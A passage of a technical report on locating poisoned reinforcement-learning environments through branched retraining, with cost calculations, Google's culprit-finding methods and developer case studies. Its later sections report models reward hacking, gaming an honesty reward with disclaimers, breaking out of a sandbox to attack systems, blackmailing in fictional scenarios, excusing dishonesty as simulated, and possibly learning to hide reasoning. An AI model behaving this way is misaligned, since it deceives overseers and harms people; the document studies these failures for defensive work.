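Ai2 has used short branches to compare sources of training text that might improve a 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics. For each branch, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) calls a microanneal, researchers took a checkpoint from the end of the first training stage, mixed a candidate source with a roughly equal amount of web text, and trained on the mixture while lowering the learning rate toward zero. Most microanneals used less than 10 billion tokens, compared with 50 billion for the full-length version.

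The effects were large enough to see in single runs. Before branching, the model solved 28.5% of 200 school mathematics problems. Training on one source of worked problems written as code left its score at 25.0%, but training on the same material rewritten in ordinary language raised it to 65.5%. With 200 problems, the standard error is about 3.4 points, much smaller than that difference. But a single run would have been too imprecise for the researchers' comparison of one, two and four copies of the same data, which gave 63.5%, 66.0% and 65.0%.

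A source that helps alone may not help in combination with others, so *Olmo 3* (2025) adds a second stage to the method. It first compares each source with a branch trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, then tests the promising sources together in a branch of 100 billion tokens. The equivalent in a search for poisoned environments is to find suspects in small pools, then confirm them on the full set of environments.

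Smaller models could further reduce the compute needed. Several groups have tested whether small models rank training data in the same order as large ones, using rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. In *Olmix* (2026), the correlation with a 1-billion-parameter model's ranking of text mixtures was above 0.89 for models of 15 million parameters or more, but 0.73 for a model of 1 million. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), the correlation was below 0.75 with the usual learning rates and above 0.92 with much smaller ones. *DataDecide* (2025) found that ranking data with models of one small size worked as well as any of eight more complex methods of extrapolation.

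These comparisons concern general performance after training on text. *SimHack* is closer to the search for poisoned environments. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would begin to hack under eight other training recipes. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.85. Their 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips, or about 28 per run. But both models came from the same family, and the study covered only two kinds of loophole.

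The smaller model also has to be able to learn the behavior. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, only two of eight models learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The searchers should first train the small model on all 4,000 environments to see whether the behavior appears. If it does, they can use the small model to find a suspect group, then use a few branches of the large model to confirm it or rule it out.

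### The cost formula

The compute for a search is

cost = R × f × C,

where R is the number of runs, f is the share of training that each run repeats, and C is the cost of a full run. Ai2's microanneals illustrate the formula. The 19 branches used 130 billion tokens in total, an average of 6.8 billion each, or 14% of a full 50-billion-token run. Multiplying 19 by 0.14 gives the equivalent of about 2.6 full runs.

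For the running example, the lower bound with seed noise was 91 runs. Branching 80% of the way through training reduces the compute they need to 91 × 0.2, or about 18 full runs. The one-round design that compares whole sets using the measured rates needs about 160 branches, which use as much compute as 32 full runs.

The share f is measured in compute rather than steps, and late steps may use more compute than early ones. Zarov and colleagues gradually raised the time limit for a rollout during training. In a run like theirs, the last 20% of the steps could take well over 20% of the compute.

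Branching from a later checkpoint can increase the total compute for the search, because a smaller effect takes more runs to detect. Suppose that branching 80% of the way through training leaves the poisoned environments too little time and halves their effect, from 8 points to 4, while the seed noise stays at 4 points. The lower bound rises from 91 runs to 307, which take as much compute as 61 full runs. Branching at 50% with the full effect would take only as much as 46.

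Seed noise may fall, however, because the branches share most of their history. If the standard deviation halved to 2 points and the effect stayed at 8, the bound would be 40 branch runs, which use as much compute as eight full runs. The searchers can estimate the standard deviation and the effect from control branches before choosing a checkpoint.

### A complete search

The following search uses the same invented numbers: 4% without a culprit, 12% with at least one, and a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds. The developer sorts the 4,000 environments into 40 groups of 100 by shared verifier code. All three culprits happen to be in one group, but the developer doesn't know this. A full run takes 44 hours and about 11,300 GPU-hours, as one of the measured 32-billion-parameter runs did, so a branch from step 800 takes about 9 hours and 2,260 GPU-hours. The developer can train 20 branches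 at a time, and each batch takes half a day including evaluation.

The searchers evaluate the saved checkpoints and choose step 800. From there, they train six branches on all 4,000 environments and six on trusted environments only, to see whether the behavior returns in each group. The behavior's rate averages about 12% in the branches trained on all environments and about 4% in those trained only on trusted ones.

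To find the culprits' group, the searchers randomly split the 40 groups in half 20 times and train one branch on each half, for 40 branches. Every branch has the same number of steps, so each environment gets about twice its usual training, but this applies equally to both halves. For each group, the searchers average the difference between the half that includes it and the half that does not. This average is about 8 points for the culprits' group and typically about 5 for the highest of the 39 harmless groups. Under these assumptions, the search identifies the right group more than 99% of the time.

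Comparing the two halves of each division also shows whether the poisoned environments are spread across several groups. If two groups contained them, the behavior would appear in both halves in about half of the divisions. If three groups did, pools of a quarter of the groups would work better than halves, and the search would need about 110 branches instead of 40.

Six branches trained without the group, on the other 3,900 environments, average about 4%, which confirms that only the group is responsible.

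Each of the next 120 branches keeps all 3,900 cleared environments and a random quarter of the 100 suspects. The dose is now almost the same as in the original run, and the pools contain plenty of ordinary training. The calculation that gave 160 branches for 4,000 environments gives about 120 for 100 suspects, again with a 99% chance of finding all three members.

To confirm the result, the developer trains six branches without the three culprits and 18 more that each add one culprit to the cleared environments. The developer then trains a new model from scratch without any of the three.

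| Step | Runs | Rounds | Days | Compute, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate saved checkpoints | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | negligible |
| Controls | 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Find the group | 40 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Leave the group out | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Find the members | 120 | 1 | 3 | 24 |
| Confirm the members | 24 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Full run without the culprits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **203** | **6** | **8.5** | **41.4** |

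The total is about 468,000 GPU-hours. If a small model could replace the large one and each run took 28 GPU-hours, as it did for Deng and colleagues, all 202 branches would take about 5,700 GPU-hours, half as much as one full run of the large model.

Searching for the group and then for its members takes 160 branches, the same as searching all 4,000 environments at once. But grouping gives the developer a useful result after 58 branches, including the controls.

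### Discarding the group instead

After the group has passed the leave-out test, the developer can discard all 100 environments and start the new full run. This route takes 59 runs, about four and a half days, and the compute of 12.6 full runs. Continuing the search to identify the individual poisoned environments takes the compute of another 28.8 full runs, or about 325,000 GPU-hours. It saves 97 harmless environments, at about 3,400 GPU-hours each.

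The six leave-out branches already show how much performance the model would lose without the group. If their benchmark scores match those of the control branches to within seed noise, the benchmarks detect little loss, and the search should stop. It should also stop if having people inspect the 100 environments would cost less than running 144 more branches, which seems likely when the environments all use the same verifier code.

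If the developer already suspects one supplier or verifier after reading rollouts, they can skip the group search. The 12 controls and six branches trained without the suspect group use as much compute as 3.6 full runs. If the behavior disappears in those six branches, the developer can discard the group without testing the other 39.

If a group is large, or is small but contains the only practice in some skill, the developer should continue the search or repair the group instead of discarding it. For example, if the developer could sort the environments only by supplier, and five suppliers had each provided 800, discarding one supplier's environments would remove a fifth of the training set. Anthropic has said that it both fixes and removes environments that encourage misaligned behavior.

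Repairing an environment is less certain to work than removing it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a language model judged that new tests had closed the loopholes in seven coding tasks, but running the tests against the exploits showed that only one had been repaired. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models kept using the same exploits in altered form when a patch restricted the visible wording but left the reward unchanged. In *Wrong the Same Way*, patches that removed the same number of verifier errors led to trained models whose accuracy differed by up to 38 points.

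The developer should therefore run every known exploit against the repaired verifier, then train six more branches with the repaired group included. This takes as much compute as 1.2 full runs, much less than finding the three poisoned environments. If the behavior returns, the developer can still discard the group.

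## Searches carried out in practice

Software engineers run this kind of search every day. When a program starts failing a test it used to pass, they test different versions of the code to find the change responsible. Each run takes minutes, so they can search thousands of times and check how often they identified the right change. AI developers have published far fewer accounts of tracing an unwanted behavior to its source in training. In those accounts, they relied mostly on rollouts and rewards and did little retraining.

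### Finding the code change that broke a test

Google keeps its code in one shared repository and cannot run every test after every change. A test may therefore pass at one version and fail many changes later, and any change in between could be responsible. Sometimes no change is responsible because the test is flaky, which means it can fail by chance while the code stays the same. This can happen when the machine is overloaded, for example.

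*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a Bayesian search that Google uses for this problem. The search assigns a starting probability to each suspected change and to the possibility that the failure was an accident. The simplest version makes all of these equal. The production version gives more weight to changes in files close to the test in the build graph, a map of which code depends on which. It also uses the test's history to estimate how likely an accidental failure is.

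Each version contains all the changes up to that point. If the test fails by chance with probability f, the results have these effects:

- A pass at version i rules out change i and every earlier one, because the method assumes that a truly broken test never passes.
- A failure at version i multiplies the probability of every later change, and of "no culprit," by f.

The program then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In this invented example, there are four changes, f is 20%, and change 2 is the culprit.

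| Result | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | No culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fails at version 2 | 38.5% | 38.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Passes at version 1 | 0% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Fails at version 2 again | 0% | 89.3% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Five more failures at version 2 would raise the probability of change 2 above 99.99%, the level at which Google's system stops.

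Every error in this model is a false alarm, but reinforcement learning probably produces more misses. Searchers who used Google's update rule would therefore clear a whole pool after one run in which the behavior happened not to appear.

### Accuracy and cost at Google

To check an answer, Google reran the test at the suspected version and the one just before it. Each check used at least eight runs, and Google repeated it 17 hours later in case the result depended on the time of day. The comparison covered 13,600 failures. Code changes had caused 8,232 of them, and the other 5,368 were accidental.

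Henderson and colleagues compared the Bayesian search with ordinary bisection that ran the test one, two, four, six or eight times at each version. Every variant of the Bayesian search was more accurate overall than every variant of bisection. When there was a culprit, the full Bayesian version was right about 97.5% of the time and bisection with single runs about 96.1%. But when the failure was accidental, the Bayesian search was much more accurate and needed slightly fewer runs than single-run bisection.

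Over all 13,600 cases, single-run bisection needed the fewest runs, and the full Bayesian search came second. Starting probabilities based on the build graph and test history reduced the number of runs but did not improve accuracy. Very flaky tests sometimes required far more runs than usual. The comparison may favor the Bayesian search somewhat, because the cases came from a production system that already used it.

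At Google, about two-thirds of the ranges of suspected changes contained no culprit, counting each range only once. The search used in production therefore often began by repeating the test at the version that had failed, to check whether the failure recurred. In a search for poisoned environments, control runs with nothing removed serve the same purpose.

### Code changes have an order

The main difference between the two searches is that code changes have an order and environments do not. Version 20 of a program contains changes 1 to 20, so every version after the faulty change contains it. Searchers can number their environments and always keep the lowest-numbered ones, as Teo and Scarlett's algorithm does, but the numbers are arbitrary.

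With reliable tests, finding one culprit among 4,000 items takes 12 runs whether or not the items have a known order. The history of the code helps because it includes a version that worked, which limits the suspects to later changes. A developer has something similar if an earlier model trained on an earlier collection of environments without learning the behavior. If the developer has since added or changed only 500 of the 4,000 environments, and all three culprits are among those 500, the counting bound falls from 34 runs to 25. The two models may differ in other ways, however, so the developer still needs control runs to show that the environments are responsible.

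Environments are easier to search than code changes in one respect, because a developer can usually leave out any combination of them. Removing an early code change may stop later ones from working, which was the main obstacle in Zeller's GDB search.

Training steps also have an order, and saved checkpoints can show when a behavior began. But each step usually includes rollouts from many environments, so knowing the step does not identify the environment.

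### When the failure rates are unknown

Google's search needs an estimate of how often a test fails by chance. *Git Bayesect* (2026) describes a tool that can work without one. The tool extends the bisection command in Git, a program for tracking code changes, to cases where a change makes a result more or less frequent. One suggested use is finding the change that made a machine-learning pipeline's pass rate on an evaluation fall from 95% to 75%.

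The tool treats the failure rates before and after the change as unknown. It describes each with a beta distribution, whose parameters α and β act like counts of failures and passes seen in advance. For each candidate change, it counts the failures y and passes n in the versions that contain the change ("new") and in those that do not ("old"). The probability of the observed results, if that candidate is the culprit, is

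[B(α_new + y_new, β_new + n_new) / B(α_new, β_new)] × [B(α_old + y_old, β_old + n_old) / B(α_old, β_old)],

where B is the beta function, a standard function that computers can evaluate directly. The tool multiplies this by the candidate's starting probability and rescales. It then tests the version that it expects to reduce the remaining uncertainty most.

Not knowing the rates makes each result less informative. Suppose an older version fails once in five runs and a newer one fails four times in five. With α = β = 1, a culprit between the two versions makes these results about three times as likely as a shared failure rate does. If the engineers already knew the rates were 20% and 80%, a culprit between the versions would make the same results 64 times as likely. Searchers who first measure the behavior rate in control runs may therefore need fewer runs later.

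The tool also assumes a single change point and independent results. Because of the independence assumption, searchers who retrain the model should enter one verdict per training run, not one result per evaluation prompt.

### How much evidence justifies a removal

*SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues, 2024) examines when Google should automatically undo a suspected code change. The culprit finder was right for 99.54% of the broken tests it examined, but only 77.37% of the changes it flagged were real culprits.

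The two figures differ because one bad change can break hundreds of tests. Suppose 995 of 1,000 searches are correct and together find 17 bad changes, while the other five each flag a different harmless change. Then 99.5% of the searches are right, but only 17 of the 22 flagged changes (77%) are bad. At Google, undoing every flagged change would have removed roughly 20 to 130 harmless changes a day.

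Even the 99.54% accuracy was below Google's target of 99.99%, making the error rate 46 times the intended one (0.46% instead of 0.01%). The calculation treats repeated runs as independent, but the time of day or the load on a machine can affect several runs together.

Google's existing rule was to undo a change only if at least ten tests pointed to it. *SafeRevert* replaces this rule with a machine-learning model that also uses the content of the change and how often the tests had failed by chance in the past. The safety limit was that fewer than 1% of reversals should be wrong. The table compares the two methods on about two weeks of data not used to train the model.

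| | At least ten tests | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Culprits removed | 860 | 1,823 |
| Share of all culprits removed | 26.3% | 55.7% |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong removals per day | 0.86 | 0.6 |

Google accepts that the system will leave many culprits in place, because wrong removals frustrate the programmers who have to investigate them. Missing a poisoned environment is usually worse than discarding a harmless one, so a developer screening environments can act on weaker evidence than Google requires.

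### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI began investigating its models' goblin metaphors in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI was checking it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the habit did not seem serious at the time.

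The use of words such as "goblin" became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful. It produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin." On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The instruction explained part of the difference, but the habit had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training contributed. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained the creature words with rollouts on the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

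Comparing outputs on the same task rules out the explanation that the words appeared more often in tasks where all outputs scored well. It also shows how the habit could grow under an algorithm such as GRPO.

The 76.2% is harder to interpret because OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the score differences. If there were 21 datasets, for example, 76.2% would be 16 of them. A reward that did not systematically favor the words would still favor them by chance in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1% of the time.

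The comparison cannot show whether the words themselves raised the scores or the reward favored a playful style in which goblins were common. If the reward favored the style, penalizing two words would leave that reward in place. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal habits too.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt requested that personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had carried over from responses with the prompt to those without it. This is plausible, although another cause affecting both settings could have produced the same pattern.

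The habit could also pass into later training through the model's own outputs. Developers sometimes reuse rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality after release, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

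OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit.

Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell when the personality was retired, but this does not test the effect of the reward, because the trained model was the same and only the instruction was removed.

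OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward. A leave-out test would show how much of the habit depended on it. Because the supervised data was a second suspect, the test would need four kinds of run:

| Nerdy reward | Creature words in the supervised data | What the run would show |
|---|---|---|
| included | included | whether the habit comes back at all |
| removed | included | whether the data is enough to cause it |
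| included | removed | whether the reward is enough to cause it |
| removed | removed | how much of the habit has another cause |

If either source alone was enough to produce the goblins, removing only the reward would not eliminate them, and the searchers might wrongly conclude that the reward was harmless. OpenAI removed both sources, which was a sensible repair but cannot separate their effects. Because the habit was mostly harmless, the existing evidence was probably enough to justify the repair without these runs.

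### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Anthropic has returned to an earlier checkpoint to remove a behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, the model Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic traced this to environments whose prompts did mention one. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty.

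Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these behaviors, and changed the environments before continuing. This resembles a leave-out branch, except that Anthropic repaired the environments instead of removing them. An experiment would also need branches with the original environments, to show how often the behaviors return from that checkpoint without a repair. One branch was enough for Anthropic's purpose, which was to continue training a better model.

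In April, Anthropic also reviewed its production environments without starting from one particular behavior, and stopped all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and allowed each one back only after repair. In the running example, the same share would be more than 400 environments. Most might be harmless with respect to any one behavior, but the figure is a reason not to assume that a large collection contains only three flawed environments.

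### Training on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic then ran an experiment close to a keep-only test. It selected 80 real environments that models had exploited during training or that reviewers had found exploitable, and trained a model the size of its Opus series on them. In simulated security exercises, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models behaved as badly.

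Anthropic reports that the trained model carried out the attack in 38% of runs in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, compared with 0% for all eight production models it tested. The difference is too large to be evaluation noise, and the comparison with the earlier checkpoint suggests that training caused it.

The experiment does not show which of the 80 environments mattered, or whether a few would have been enough. Searchers could investigate this by training on random subsets of the 80. They would also need control runs on 80 sound environments, to check whether long training on so few environments contributes to the behavior by itself.

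### A difference that looked like seed noise

To find the source of biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic first used classifiers to sort rollouts by behavior, training stage and task type. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in certain graphical-interface tasks, some of which had no working solution.

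Such a cluster is a candidate for a leave-out test. But in those task types, the rate of the behavior fell from about 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. If the environments had consistently rewarded the behavior, the rate would more likely have risen.

Anthropic found stronger evidence that some useful environments were missing. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without a few early environments designed to teach appropriate limits, for example by rewarding the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without them had slightly worse alignment scores, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. Employees also found that version easier to use, so Anthropic released it.

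Anthropic now considers leaving out those environments a mistake. The episode shows that a developer with only one run of each version can mistake a real effect for seed noise. The second version also had a new penalty for unnecessary questions, so the comparison was not a clean leave-out test.

In a later experiment, Anthropic returned to a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning and continued training with a wider range of such environments. It scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 2.8 after training with the additional environments, and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Measuring how much of this difference depends on the seed would take more training runs.

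### When there is no short list of culprits

Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that a gap in safety training was the main reason Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. The safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and rarely involved tools. They had considered two other explanations, that the safety training rewarded this behavior by mistake and that the model had learned it from other training tasks.

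Part of the evidence against a harmful set of environments was that alignment improved during reinforcement learning, when such a set should have made it worse. Adding tool descriptions to existing safety environments also reduced the misaligned behavior considerably, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

A leave-out search cannot find the cause of a behavior that results from a missing environment. The behavior would persist whichever environments the searchers removed, and could become more common if they removed some of the existing safety training. Searchers can check for this early by training a branch without any of the suspect environments. If that branch still shows the behavior, they should consider which environments to add.

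A flaw can also affect almost every environment. In an account of monitoring a model's written reasoning, OpenAI reports that an agent discovered two reward hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments. In such a case, nearly every pool would contain a flawed environment, so the developer would have to look for a shared flaw instead, for example in the code that runs the tests.

OpenAI describes a similarly widespread change in its o3 and newer models, which reasoned more about features of the test situation as reinforcement learning progressed. Because this happened across diverse environments, searching for a few responsible ones would again be a poor starting point.

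Developers sometimes know about a flaw in training before they know whether it had any effect. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* examines cases in which OpenAI mistakenly scored models' written reasoning, or chains of thought, during training, which could teach models to hide what they were doing. OpenAI found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.
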